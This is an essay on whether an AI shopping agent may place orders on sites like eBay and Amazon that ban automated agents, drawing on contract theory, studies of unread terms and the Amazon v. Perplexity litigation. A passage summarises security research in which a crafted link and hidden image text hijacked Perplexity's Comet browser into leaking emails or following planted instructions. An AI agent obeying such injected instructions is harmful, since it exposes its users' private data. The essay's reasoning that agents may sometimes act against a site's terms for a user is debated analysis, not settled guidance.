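In *Contract as Promise* (1981), the legal scholar Charles Fried argued that contracts are promises. His "promise principle" is that people can impose obligations on themselves where none existed before. In a passage quoted in Barnett's *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent* (2011), Fried explains that a person who promises deliberately uses a convention that gives someone else moral grounds to expect something. The promiser was free not to invite that trust, so breaking the promise abuses it, much as a lie does.

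A promise can bind you even if what you promised has no value in itself. Klass (2020), in *Promise, Agreement, Contract*, points out that promising can turn a morally neutral act into a required one, and that the person who received the promise can release you from it. This would explain why eBay's permission could matter even if eBay never checked the agent, since the permission would release the woman from her promise.

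Whether she gave her word is less clear. Klass defines a promise as a statement that expresses an intention to take on a moral obligation by making that statement. Most people who click "I agree" are only trying to get to the next page. eBay could answer that the button has a plain meaning that her private thoughts don't change, just as a man who says "I promise" with his fingers crossed has still promised.

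Barnett thinks the law needs something like this answer, and that Fried's theory has trouble providing it. Courts generally hold people to what they appeared to agree to, because nobody can read minds. Barnett therefore bases contracts on consent, by which he means showing an intention to be legally bound. If "yes" ordinarily means yes, someone who says it is usually bound even if they secretly believe it means no. In *Consenting to Form Contracts*, Barnett (2002) uses this account to defend form contracts as entirely legitimate, though judges may need to look harder at some of their terms than at negotiated ones.

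This helps eBay more in court than in an argument about ethics. For Barnett, consenting to a contract means accepting legal responsibility if you break your promise. He separates that responsibility from any moral commitment in the promise, and treats keeping promises as a matter of private morality. So the woman has accepted that eBay may cancel her order or close her account, but Barnett's theory leaves open whether sending an agent would also be wrong.

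Perhaps she made an agreement that falls short of a promise. Klass gives the example of agreeing with a friend to read and discuss a book. Neither has promised, and the friend could still sensibly ask "Do you promise?" But Klass might wrong the friend by not reading it, perhaps because the friend was relying on the plan. If clicking "I agree" is like this, her duty depends largely on what eBay relies on. eBay certainly relies on customers to pay, but it has less reason to rely on them to avoid using AI agents, because it must know that hardly any of them have read the clause.

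### How few people read the terms

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service would have taken about 16 minutes to read at a normal speed, but people spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98 percent missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Nobody thinks that those who accepted have a duty to give up a child, so clicking "I agree" can't create a duty to do whatever the terms require.

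Real shoppers read even less than people in experiments, who may be careless because nothing is at stake. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They found that only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and that most of those read no more than a small part of it.

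Defenders of standard contracts have long argued that most customers don't need to read them. Under the "informed minority" hypothesis, a few careful buyers will shop elsewhere if the terms are bad, and sellers who can't tell them from careless buyers will offer everybody decent terms. If this were true, the woman could trust eBay's terms without reading them. But the minority has to be large enough for sellers to notice. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde's 1979 economic model, which underlies the hypothesis, included an example in which a third of buyers were informed about prices.

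In a 2009 working paper with a slightly smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost software companies to offer one term that buyers like, maintenance and support. A company would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer it, probably even if there were ten times as many informed buyers. So if software licences are fair, the informed minority can't be what keeps them fair. Bakos and colleagues accept that concern for their reputation may still restrain sellers. It may restrain eBay too, but customers are unlikely to complain about a clause they don't know exists.

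AI agents could change this, because they can read a long contract in seconds. If enough of them compared terms and avoided shops with bad ones, they might become the informed minority that the theory requires. But their users would also have to care about the terms. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that software shoppers who read the licence were just as likely to buy when it was one-sided. A shop that bans agents also excludes the only visitors likely to read its terms.

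### Is unread boilerplate a contract at all?

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argues in *Boilerplate* (2013) that contracts like eBay's don't involve real agreement. Feldman (2014) summarises her argument in *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts* before criticising it. In what Radin calls World A, people negotiate and freely choose a deal that satisfies them both. In World B, the world of boilerplate, a consumer enters a contract "without knowing it, or at least without being able to do anything about it". Radin calls these "purported contracts". She argues that treating them like World A contracts stretches the idea of consent to cover people who chose nothing, and she calls this normative degradation.

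If Radin is right, the woman's click was not a promise, so the agent would not be helping her break one. But Radin is mostly concerned with clauses that take away legal rights, such as the right to go to court. Whether an automation ban takes away anything comparable depends on whether people have a right to act through software, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

Feldman, a government contracts lawyer, objects that Radin revives a theory the law has rejected, that people are bound only by what they privately meant. He says Radin pays too little attention to the principle that buyers have a duty to read what they sign. He argues that the law already has ways to protect consumers from unfair terms, and that Radin's overhaul would damage the whole system of consumer contracts because nearly all contracts consist largely of standard forms.

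These are good reasons for courts to keep enforcing form contracts, but weaker reasons to think that anyone made a promise. A duty to read lets a court treat people as though they had read a contract, so that firms can rely on signatures, but it doesn't make people read. Even *Defending Form Contract Consent* accepts that reading these contracts is probably irrational for consumers, so it would be strange to say that the woman has a moral duty to read one before buying a lamp.

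Still, the legal scholar David Hoffman cites an experiment by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan in which participants often faulted consumers for failing to read bad terms. Radin's view is also too sweeping if it means that nothing in World B binds anybody. If the woman bought the lamp and then refused to pay because she had never read eBay's terms, few people would take her side. She knew she was buying a lamp and what it cost.

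### Blanket assent and surprising clauses

The influential American contract scholar Karl Llewellyn offered a theory in 1960 that explains why she must pay. He argued that a customer specifically agrees only to the few terms the parties discussed and to the general type of deal. The customer also gives blanket assent to the rest of the form, as long as its terms are not unreasonable or indecent and don't undercut the main bargain. In *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, Hillman and Rachlinski conclude that blanket assent should apply to internet contracts too, alongside the legal doctrines that strike down unfair terms.

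A user who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms is like a lodger who agrees to the house rules before seeing them. The lodger should wash his dishes and keep quiet after eleven. If the rules also require him to lend the landlord his car, he can fairly say that he never agreed to that.

eBay's ban is more like the rule about dishes. It isn't indecent, and it leaves the woman free to buy the lamp by hand. Whether it is unreasonable depends on how strictly we apply the word. A ban that is sensible in the last seconds of an auction and pointless for a lamp with forty in stock is probably not an unreasonable rule, even if it has unreasonable results. So Llewellyn's theory gives her some duty to follow it. But it also requires the agent to judge whether the clause is reasonable, and people who favour deference wanted to spare it that judgment.

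Other theories differ on which terms we consent to. In *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts* (2024), Ching reports that scholars' answers range from everything except the "radically unexpected" to only what the parties specifically negotiated. A ban on bots is hardly a radical surprise on a large website, but it may be more surprising that the ban covers an assistant that buys one lamp for its owner. Ching argues that we consent to pay the market price. On that view, the buyer would consent to pay for the lamp but apparently not to the ban.

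One possible test is whether a customer would have refused the whole deal if she had known about the clause. *Norm Shifting by Contract* (Eigen, 2015) explains a similar test from an influential summary of American contract law. That test excludes a standard term only if the firm has reason to believe that the customer would have rejected the agreement because of it. Few people would have stayed off eBay to keep the right to send an agent, so the ban easily passes. Eigen objects that the test gets weaker as people get used to bad terms, because the more they put up with, the more a firm can reasonably believe they will accept.

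Barnett would handle surprising terms by having the law start from what ordinary customers expect. A firm that wants something different can then write an express clause, giving customers notice so that they can decide whether to accept it. This would be fair if customers saw the clause, but the notice reaches almost nobody when only one or two in a thousand open the document.

Suppose also that the woman joined eBay in 2012. The terms may have banned "automated means" even then, but she could hardly have had today's AI agents in mind. In *Consent and Disagreement*, Bagchi (2023) observes that people disagree about how long consent lasts and which changes in circumstances it survives. Her example is a man who agreed in November 2019 to buy a property but couldn't complete the purchase when it was due, while his wife was in hospital with COVID-19. A court let the sellers keep his deposit of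 more than $180,000, although he had never understood his promise to be unconditional.

He at least knew that he was buying a house on a fixed date. A click from 2012 is much weaker evidence of what the woman accepts about AI agents. eBay can reply that she kept using the site after it announced its new wording in 2026, which is a fair point if she read the announcement.

### People keep terms they chose

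*The Behavioral Theory of Contract* (Eigen, 2009) describes an experiment that tested whether having a say in a contract makes people more likely to keep it. In return for a free DVD, 1,860 Americans took an online survey. Zev Eigen designed it to make them want to quit, and didn't tell them that it had 480 questions. Three of the four groups accepted a contract that required them to finish. The first only ticked a box below standard terms. The second also chose between two minor terms about future contact from the researchers. The third chose the important term, by agreeing either to finish the survey or to give up their choice of DVD. The fourth group had no contract.

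| What people agreed to | Average questions answered before trying to quit |
|---|---|
| Chose the term requiring them to finish | 106.8 |
| Chose between two minor terms | 91.9 |
| Ticked a box below standard terms | 82.4 |
| No contract | 78.1 |

Ticking the box made no detectable difference, since the gap between 82.4 and 78.1 could be due to chance. But people who chose the term answered significantly more questions than those who ticked the box.

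The experiment doesn't show that the choice itself mattered, because people who chose the term must also have noticed it, while those who ticked the box could easily have missed it. Eigen also excluded the 26 people who preferred to give up their choice of DVD, and they may have been the least willing to answer questions. People also sometimes ignore duties they have, so their behaviour can't settle whether a click creates one.

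The next part of the experiment fits Fried's view better. When people with a contract tried to quit, Eigen showed some of them a reminder that they had made a binding promise and should live up to their word, and showed others a warning about breach of contract. People without a contract saw a simple request to continue. After the promise reminder, 70.5 percent answered at least one more question, compared with 46 percent after the legal warning and 50.5 percent after the simple request. On average, people who saw the promise reminder answered 47.7 more questions, while those who saw the legal warning answered 18.1.

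Many people seem to accept that they gave their word once someone points it out, even if they only filled in an ordinary online form. They might feel this less strongly towards eBay than towards university researchers who were about to send them a free film, but the result is still evidence that a click means something to people.

### Instructions in the fine print

Most criticism of boilerplate concerns clauses that protect a firm from lawsuits. An automation ban instead tells customers how to behave. In *Relational Contracts of Adhesion*, Hoffman calls such terms "precatory fine print", meaning they express the firm's wishes more than they create rights it expects to enforce in court. Other examples are terms that tell people to choose strong passwords or be civil to one another.

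Hoffman's main illustration is the 2012 terms of the streaming service HBO Go, which banned robots and data mining in the same ten words that Amazon's licence uses today. Wording shared by a television service and a shop probably doesn't reflect much thought about either, and Hoffman says lawyers typically assemble consumer contracts from old ones. An agent that treats a ban as evidence of harm should therefore give copied language less weight than a rule written for the particular site.

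The usual explanation for why firms put instructions where nobody will read them is that a firm can ignore most breaches and still point to the clause when a customer becomes a serious nuisance. If eBay regards its ban this way, it doesn't really expect the woman to follow it, and she betrays little trust by sending an agent. Hoffman thinks this explanation is incomplete, because invoking the clause would often hurt a firm's reputation, and a firm that wanted to influence its customers could find a better way to tell them.

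Hoffman interviewed lawyers and studied terms from companies including Tumblr, Kickstarter, Etsy and Airbnb, and found clauses that seemed meant for users to read. The drafters said these clauses worked because they drew on the company's brand and gave up some of its legal protections. Hoffman calls the result a relational contract of adhesion. The company still writes it, but it has some features of a long-term deal between parties who have to get along.

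A clause has a better claim to create a duty when it is plainly worded and the reason for it is clear. If Etsy asks sellers in plain words to be honest about what they make by hand, a seller who clicks "I agree" knows what she is agreeing to and can see why buyers would care. eBay could similarly put the sentence "Please place this order yourself" next to the "buy" button. Someone who read that and clicked would come much closer to making a promise.

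### An agent that never agreed

The woman's agent hasn't promised eBay anything. Terms like Target's count a robot's visit as acceptance, but if they bind anyone, they bind the person who sent the robot. The agent could still do wrong by helping her break a promise.

Suppose a man promises his neighbour that he will trim their shared hedge himself, then pays a gardener to do it. If the gardener knows about the promise, he should probably mention it. He might even refuse the job if the neighbour had a serious reason for wanting the promise, such as a previous gardener who poisoned the roses. But if the man says the neighbour won't mind, and the gardener has no reason to doubt him, few people would blame the gardener for trimming the hedge. The gardener has some reason to respect the promise, but a weaker one than the man who made it.

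Similarly, the agent should tell the woman that eBay's terms forbid it to place the order, since it has probably read them and she hasn't. If she would rather keep to the terms, it should let her place the order herself. If she still wants the agent to place it, her duty to eBay gives the agent only a slight reason to refuse. Telling her also makes her consent better informed than it was when she joined, because from then on she uses eBay knowing about the ban.

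An agent that opens a new account for her can't plead ignorance, because it can read every clause before it clicks "I agree". If it agrees in her name to a ban on agents and immediately starts shopping, it has made an agreement that it intended to break. An honest agent should ask her what to do before it clicks, even if it would have bought the lamp through her old account.

An agent's developer may also have obligations. When eBay and OpenAI agreed to test an agent, both companies could read the terms and presumably negotiate them. If their contract limits what the agent may buy, OpenAI has made a real promise, and the agent should respect those limits whatever a customer says.

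### How much duty is left

Consent can be more or less voluntary. In *Voluntary Obligation and Contract*, Bagchi (2019) compares farmers who promise to help with a neighbour's harvest. One has no other way to get help with his own, while another enjoys hard work and wants to be a good neighbour. Both promises bind, but Bagchi argues that a person's reasons to honour a promise should carry less weight when circumstances left them little choice.

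The woman's consent to the ban is weak by this standard. She didn't see the clause and couldn't have changed it, and eBay had little reason to think she had made up her mind about agents. But she did choose to join eBay, and nobody needs a desk lamp the way the first farmer needs his harvest. Her click therefore creates a slight duty to respect eBay's rules when doing so burdens her little. A seller whose livelihood depends on eBay has less choice about joining, so a similar click would create an even weaker duty.

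A slight duty can still decide close cases. If another shop sells the same lamp at the same price and allows agents, the woman's agent should buy it there. If only eBay has it and she would struggle to place the order herself, perhaps because she has arthritis, her need easily outweighs any duty she took on by clicking "I agree".

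## What platforms are protecting: evidence from their conduct

If clicking "I agree" creates only a slight duty to follow eBay's ban, the case for following it depends largely on what the ban protects. Critics say such bans mostly protect the platform's income, while platforms say they protect customers. Outsiders can look for evidence of a company's motives in which agents it blocks, which ones it lets in and which of its other rules it enforces. A company that sues also has to name the harm it has suffered, as Amazon did in its November 2025 suit against Perplexity.

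### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Before Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an AI assistant, Amazon told the company that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon knew Perplexity from the earlier "Buy with Pro" feature, so it had some basis for distrust, but it can't have based the refusal on how Comet treated customers.

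Perplexity declined to label visits by its assistant, Comet, in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon's complaint says the company contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September 2025. The complaint says he "did not deny" that Comet was shopping without identifying itself, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports.

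Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon calling Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon alleged that Comet harmed security by sending private account information to Perplexity's servers. It also said that Comet made shopping worse for customers by ignoring the recommendations Amazon tailors to them.

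According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon also argued that traffic from AI agents forces it to filter out fraudulent impressions (displays of an ad) before it charges advertisers. Many of these advertisers are sellers on Amazon's own site, who lose money when they pay for ads shown only to a program. So Amazon pays for filtering that protects other people. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself so that it could shut Comet out, but identification would also make filtering much easier. The advertising complaint is therefore a better argument for identification than for a ban.

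In March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept Comet out of customers' accounts until the case was decided. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, she thought the question was close. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had permitted. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start.

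### What the appeals court decided

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out Chesney's order on 4 August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that much of the decision depended on how Comet works. When a customer asks Comet to find a lamp on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for where to go next. Only her computer communicates with Amazon.

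Both laws apply to a person who gains access to a computer without authorization or causes someone else to. Because the court saw the assistant as a tool, it treated the customer as the one who gains access. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubts about a criminal law against liability. Amazon's reading might have made people criminals just for shopping with Comet.

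The judges' assessment of harm is better evidence of what Amazon was protecting. To get the order, Amazon had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money couldn't later make good. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), a detailed summary of the opinion, reports that the court found Amazon's evidence weak. The court thought a less satisfying shopping experience was a more abstract harm to a shop's reputation than customers receiving the wrong product, and it expected customers to blame the assistant they had chosen. It also found that Amazon had offered only limited evidence of security risks.

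Amazon was in a good position to prove any such harm, since it has records of every return, refund and disputed payment. The lack of strong evidence therefore suggests that Comet had not yet caused Amazon much trouble. But PPC Land reports that Perplexity made the browser free to everyone only on 2 October 2025, about a month before the lawsuit. A short record with few users is weak evidence of what would happen if most customers sent agents.

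The court's remark about consumer choice is narrower than it seems out of context. The judges wrote that an order against Perplexity would impair that choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". They had already concluded that Comet probably broke neither law, and were explaining why an order against probably lawful conduct would not serve the public. They had not compared prices or satisfaction among people who shopped with and without Comet, and the remark is not a finding that Amazon blocked Comet to protect its advertising.

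### What the ruling leaves open

The judges stressed that they had settled little. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", they wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They were only predicting who would win, based on the evidence so far, and they sent the case back to the district court.

Their reasoning also depends on Comet's design. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that a company might still be liable if its servers communicated directly with a shop's, or if it controlled its agent more closely. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the three judges, John Hinderaker, noted that Congress had not designed the 1986 law with AI agents in mind and warned of unintended consequences if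 courts stretched it to cover them.

Judge Chesney had held that Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's consent. The appeals court did not decide whether she was right, because it concluded that Perplexity had not gained access to anything. So the appeals court's decision doesn't establish that a customer may let in an agent that the shop has refused.

Other claims also remain possible. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass, which here means interfering with someone's computers, and tortious interference, which roughly means wrongfully getting someone to break a contract. The court added in a footnote that its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service for users.

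That footnote leaves Amazon free to act against its own customers, the people it least wants to lose. It had apparently tried this already. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon first suspended customers' accounts and then reversed course. Self-interest could easily explain the reversal, because a shop that suspends loyal customers loses their future orders. The reversal would also make sense if Amazon had decided that the customers had done nothing very wrong. Either way, customers who send an agent risk suspension.

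In comments added to McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, describes a problem that the ruling doesn't solve: site owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but they will claim more than they need. If contract law gives them all they ask for, ordinary people could run into legal trouble for visiting a website without first checking whether they were allowed to.

### The contract claims and Meta's Muse

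Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider. In its petition, Amazon warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" and argued that website owners are best placed to guard against them, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The refusal left the August ruling in place.

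Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do. The allegation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling rested on a description of what those servers do.

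The change of legal theory is consistent with Amazon protecting either its customers or its advertising, since a company with either motive would look for another law after losing under the first. It does show that Amazon wants to keep Comet out enough to go on paying lawyers after an appeals court called its evidence of harm weak.

The day before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had launched a few days earlier. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. It came after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that the agent was unauthorized and that its access broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". These customers learn of the rule when it affects them, without having to find a clause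 in a long document.

Amazon's objections to Muse resemble its objections to Comet. Besides complaining about stored login details, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and that Meta never told Amazon the agent would visit its store. According to Constantin, Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data and showing people products without regard to their shopping history. The appeals court had dismissed a similar complaint about a worse shopping experience as abstract seven weeks earlier.

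The objection about login details is more serious for Muse than for Comet. According to Perplexity's technical description, a Comet user's login details stay on her own device. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers and keeps login details in secure storage there. This gives Amazon a reason to worry that is unrelated to advertising. Even if the agent can't see the login details, as Meta says, one company would hold them for a very large number of Amazon accounts, and a thief who broke into that storage could do far more damage than one who broke into a single laptop.

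Muse's design might also make the August ruling less useful to Meta. If Meta's cloud computers contact Amazon directly, a court could decide that Meta itself accesses Amazon's servers, a possibility the judges left open.

### Advertising income

Amazon's advertising business has grown quickly during the dispute. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that the business brought in about $68.6 billion in 2025, 22 percent more than the year before. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported over $70 billion for the latest twelve months. EMARKETER expects $83.34 billion for all of 2026.

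Advertising revenue is a small part of Amazon's sales but probably a larger part of its profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had net sales of $200.6 billion and operating income of $27.5 billion, according to Amazon (2026). Advertising brought in $19.8 billion, just under a tenth of those sales. Selling a place at the top of a search page costs much less than buying, storing and delivering a lamp. If half of the advertising revenue were profit, that profit would be over a third of the company's operating income.

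Perplexity said in court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising. This is quite a good argument about Amazon's motive, because Amazon loses those advertising views even when the agent buys exactly what the customer wanted. But in making it, Perplexity also admitted that Comet costs Amazon money, and Amazon would be entitled to mention that cost openly.

A company's advertising income shows only that it has a motive. Comparing companies gives better evidence of whether the motive matters. PPC Land mentions research from September 2025 that found most merchants welcomed shopping through AI, with Amazon as the main exception. EMARKETER similarly expects that smaller shops may welcome visits from agents if the visits lead to sales. Small shops have less money for security than Amazon does, so they would probably be more worried if agents were a serious danger to shops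 in general.

That comparison favours the critics, but large companies differ from small ones in other ways. Amazon stores payment details for a huge number of people, which makes it a more attractive target. Banks don't depend on advertising to shoppers, but JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab still block agents from customer accounts, so a company can have other reasons to keep agents out.

### Amazon's own agents and its business partners

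Amazon lets its own software, Rufus and Buy for Me, help people shop. When Perplexity pointed to these products, Amazon told the district court in January 2026 that its agent was different and that the comparison distracted from the real harm (Mealey's, *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). By April, Perplexity was telling the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

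Amazon knows its own agent better than anyone else's, which would justify checking outside agents more carefully but not refusing one that had passed the same checks. The charge of self-preferencing therefore depends on whether Amazon would ever let such an agent in.

So far Amazon seems to have kept out nearly everyone, including companies it does business with. In August 2025 it updated the file that lists which pages automated visitors may read, excluding software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI have large deals with Amazon, and Constantin describes Meta as a business partner too. TechSpot says Amazon is still working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. If Amazon were simply selling access to its business partners, it should have admitted these companies first.

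This pattern rules out one crude version of the case against Amazon, but not the more plausible version, that it wants all shopping to pass through its own pages and assistant. A company with that aim would also keep out its partners' agents, but so would a company worried about badly made agents, until it had a way to test them. If Amazon published a test, whether it then admitted the agents that passed would help show which explanation is right.

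Amazon's talks with makers of outside agents suggest that it might let such agents in. When Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the talks to investors on 30 October 2025, he stressed that customers must have a good experience. Kaba's letter to Perplexity is dated the following day. Blocking one agent while negotiating with the makers of others is normal business, and a firm that can refuse entry will get better terms. A future deal that required partners to prove that their agents resist fraud would support Amazon's account of its conduct, while one that required them to show sponsored products would support Perplexity's.

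### eBay's approved partners

eBay's apparent exemption for OpenAI's agent gives a clearer view of what its ban is for, though less is known about how eBay grants permission. eBay evidently doesn't think an order is harmful just because software placed it. If it did, it would have no reason to test such an agent with OpenAI.

That is evidence in the case of the woman's lamp. It removes one justification for the ban, that a purchase by an agent is bad in itself, so eBay has to say what is wrong with her agent in particular. The agent might be insecure, or eBay might have no way to contact its developer if something went wrong.

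A rule with exceptions can still be sincere, though. A hospital's rule against strangers in a ward is more sensible because it lets nurses in. But it matters how people earn the exception. Checking their training protects patients, while selling badges to anyone who pays has little to do with patients, and a visitor who was turned away could then reasonably doubt that she was a danger to them.

eBay's clause doesn't say which kind of badge it offers, and neither a partnership nor an exemption settles the matter. It would help to know whether a small developer with a well-secured agent and no commercial deal could get the same permission. If several had applied and eBay had turned them all down without a test, the critics would have a strong case that the ban mainly protects eBay's bargaining position. If eBay had tested them and rejected only the unsafe ones, the ban would look much more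 like the hospital's rule.

### Security problems that researchers have found

Some of the evidence supports the platforms. In August 2025 the security company LayerX found that a specially written link could make Perplexity's Comet browser reveal a user's emails and calendar. That October, researchers at Brave reported that almost invisible text inside an image could give the browser instructions. These findings add to Brave's demonstration with a Reddit page. PPC Land reports that Perplexity allegedly responded to LayerX's warning by saying it saw "no security impact".

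Both companies stand to gain from such reports, since LayerX sells browser security and Brave makes a browser that competes with Comet. But other people can check a demonstration, so its source matters less than it would for an opinion. Perplexity's alleged reply is more worrying than the flaws, because every browser has flaws and users depend on its developer to take reports of them seriously. If a developer dismisses a report, the platform has a better claim to decide for itself whether to allow the software.

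The researchers showed what an attacker could do, but they didn't show that anyone had stolen from an Amazon account. Their work is therefore compatible with the appeals court's view that Amazon had limited evidence of security harm. To get a court order, a company must prove that it is likely to be harmed, although a careful engineer might reasonably act on a demonstration alone.

These findings make a good case for blocking Comet in the autumn of 2025 until Perplexity had repaired it. They make a weaker case for a rule against agents in general, because Comet's flaws are good evidence only about Comet and perhaps about agents built in a similar way. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, according to PYMNTS. The flaws also don't explain Amazon's complaint about agents skipping recommendations, which doesn't expose the customer, the seller or the shop to the losses that a hijacked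 browser can cause.

Security is probably one of Amazon's real reasons, but not the only one. The best evidence for a second motive is that Amazon keeps citing recommendations and the shopping experience, which are closely tied to its income but unrelated to theft.

### A fairness rule that costs money to enforce

Ticket limits are a good test of whether a platform will protect customers when doing so is expensive, because a ticket seller can earn more when brokers break the limits. Amazon's ban on agents doesn't show this, because keeping agents out also protects Amazon's income.

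Suppose, with invented prices, that a ticket seller charges a 20 percent fee on every sale. If a fan buys a $100 seat and goes to the concert, the company collects $20. If a broker buys the seat and resells it for $250 on the same company's website, the company collects another $50. Enforcing the limit against that broker therefore costs the company $50 a seat, plus whatever it pays people to look for false accounts.

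In a 2025 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ticketmaster of responding to this incentive by tolerating brokers' fake accounts, which Ticketmaster denies. A judge let the case continue in September 2026, but no court has yet found that Ticketmaster did what the Commission alleges.

Brokers could have broken the limits on a large scale even if Ticketmaster tried hard to stop them. Some false accounts look like real ones, and stricter checks would lock out genuine fans who had changed their phone or address. The allegation that Ticketmaster allowed the practice is more damaging. Useful evidence would show whether staff knowingly left particular brokers' accounts open, and whether they rejected ways of catching brokers because of the lost fees.

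If the Commission proves its case, it will have shown that one large platform enforced a fairness rule less firmly when enforcement cost it money. That would not prove that the limit was never meant to help fans, or that it helped none of them. A rule can restrain ordinary buyers, who mostly obey it, even if brokers get round it. Police ignore a lot of speeding, but most people still think speed limits save lives. A finding against Ticketmaster would also be weak evidence about eBay, which sells different things and faces more competition.

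The case does count against judging a rule's importance by how firmly the platform enforces it, which assumes that a company puts its effort where the harm is greatest. Amazon has spent a year in court over an agent whose harm it has struggled to prove, while Ticketmaster may have tolerated brokers who took seats from thousands of fans. An agent that judged rules this way could refuse to buy a lamp but help a broker's customer buy twelve seats. A block is still a reason to stop, because an honest agent doesn't force its way in, but an agent learns almost nothing from being let through about whether anyone will be worse off.

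## Who bears the cost when an agent ignores a ban?

If the woman's agent buys the lamp in breach of eBay's terms, the seller still gets paid and eBay still collects its commission, though eBay may lose some advertising income. Anyone else would be worse off only if the agent took something they wanted, slowed the site down, reduced the income that pays for something customers share, or exposed private information. Software has done each of these things, but much of the evidence concerns resellers' bots and scrapers, so it is less informative about an agent running an errand for one person.

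### Tickets, tables and appointments

The American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), in which the economist Eric Budish discusses ticket resale, cites an estimate that about 5 percent of event tickets were resold before the internet. Ticketmaster has put the brokers' share at 20 percent, and told Budish that it might reach 90 percent for some events. Resellers used to stand in line, which limited how much they could buy, but software can buy tickets all over the country at once. When a $50 ticket resells for $200, the fan pays an extra $150, most of which goes to the broker, not the singer.

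The Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against Ticketmaster gives an idea of the scale. The FTC cites an internal review in which five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, an average of 95 tickets per event. It also alleges that Ticketmaster decided against an identity check in 2021 because it was "too effective". *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Ticketmaster's parent company replied in October 2026 that the FTC was distorting the law and punishing Ticketmaster for what scalpers did. The dispute is mainly about who is to blame. If the ticket count is right, other fans missed those seats or paid more for them, whoever was at fault.

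People can do the same harm without bots. In another case, the FTC accused the broker Elite Events of using 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert where the limit was six per buyer. The accounts averaged fewer than four tickets each, so each one could have looked innocent. The FTC says the broker employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets. A ban on automated buying wouldn't have stopped them from buying by hand, and other fans would still have lost seats to one buyer posing as dozens.

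The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, collected more thorough official evidence on driving tests in Great Britain for its *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). The government agency that runs the tests charges £62 for a test that costs it about £86, so it has no profit to protect by keeping bots out. Resellers use bots to book appointments soon after their release under one learner's licence number, then swap in another learner who pays.

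Some learners paid up to £500. When the agency asked the public about booking problems, 31 percent of the 21,656 people who answered the question said they had used a reseller. People with a grievance are more likely to reply, so the true share may well be lower. Swaps between learners rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, but some of these were legitimate swaps by driving instructors to put their most prepared pupils first.

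Bots are also only part of the reason for the queue. The average wait grew from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. The pandemic prevented an estimated 1.1 million tests, more people were passing the theory test, and the agency had added only 83 examiners since early 2021. The agency can't tell a bot's booking from a person's, so nobody knows how many of those weeks are due to bots.

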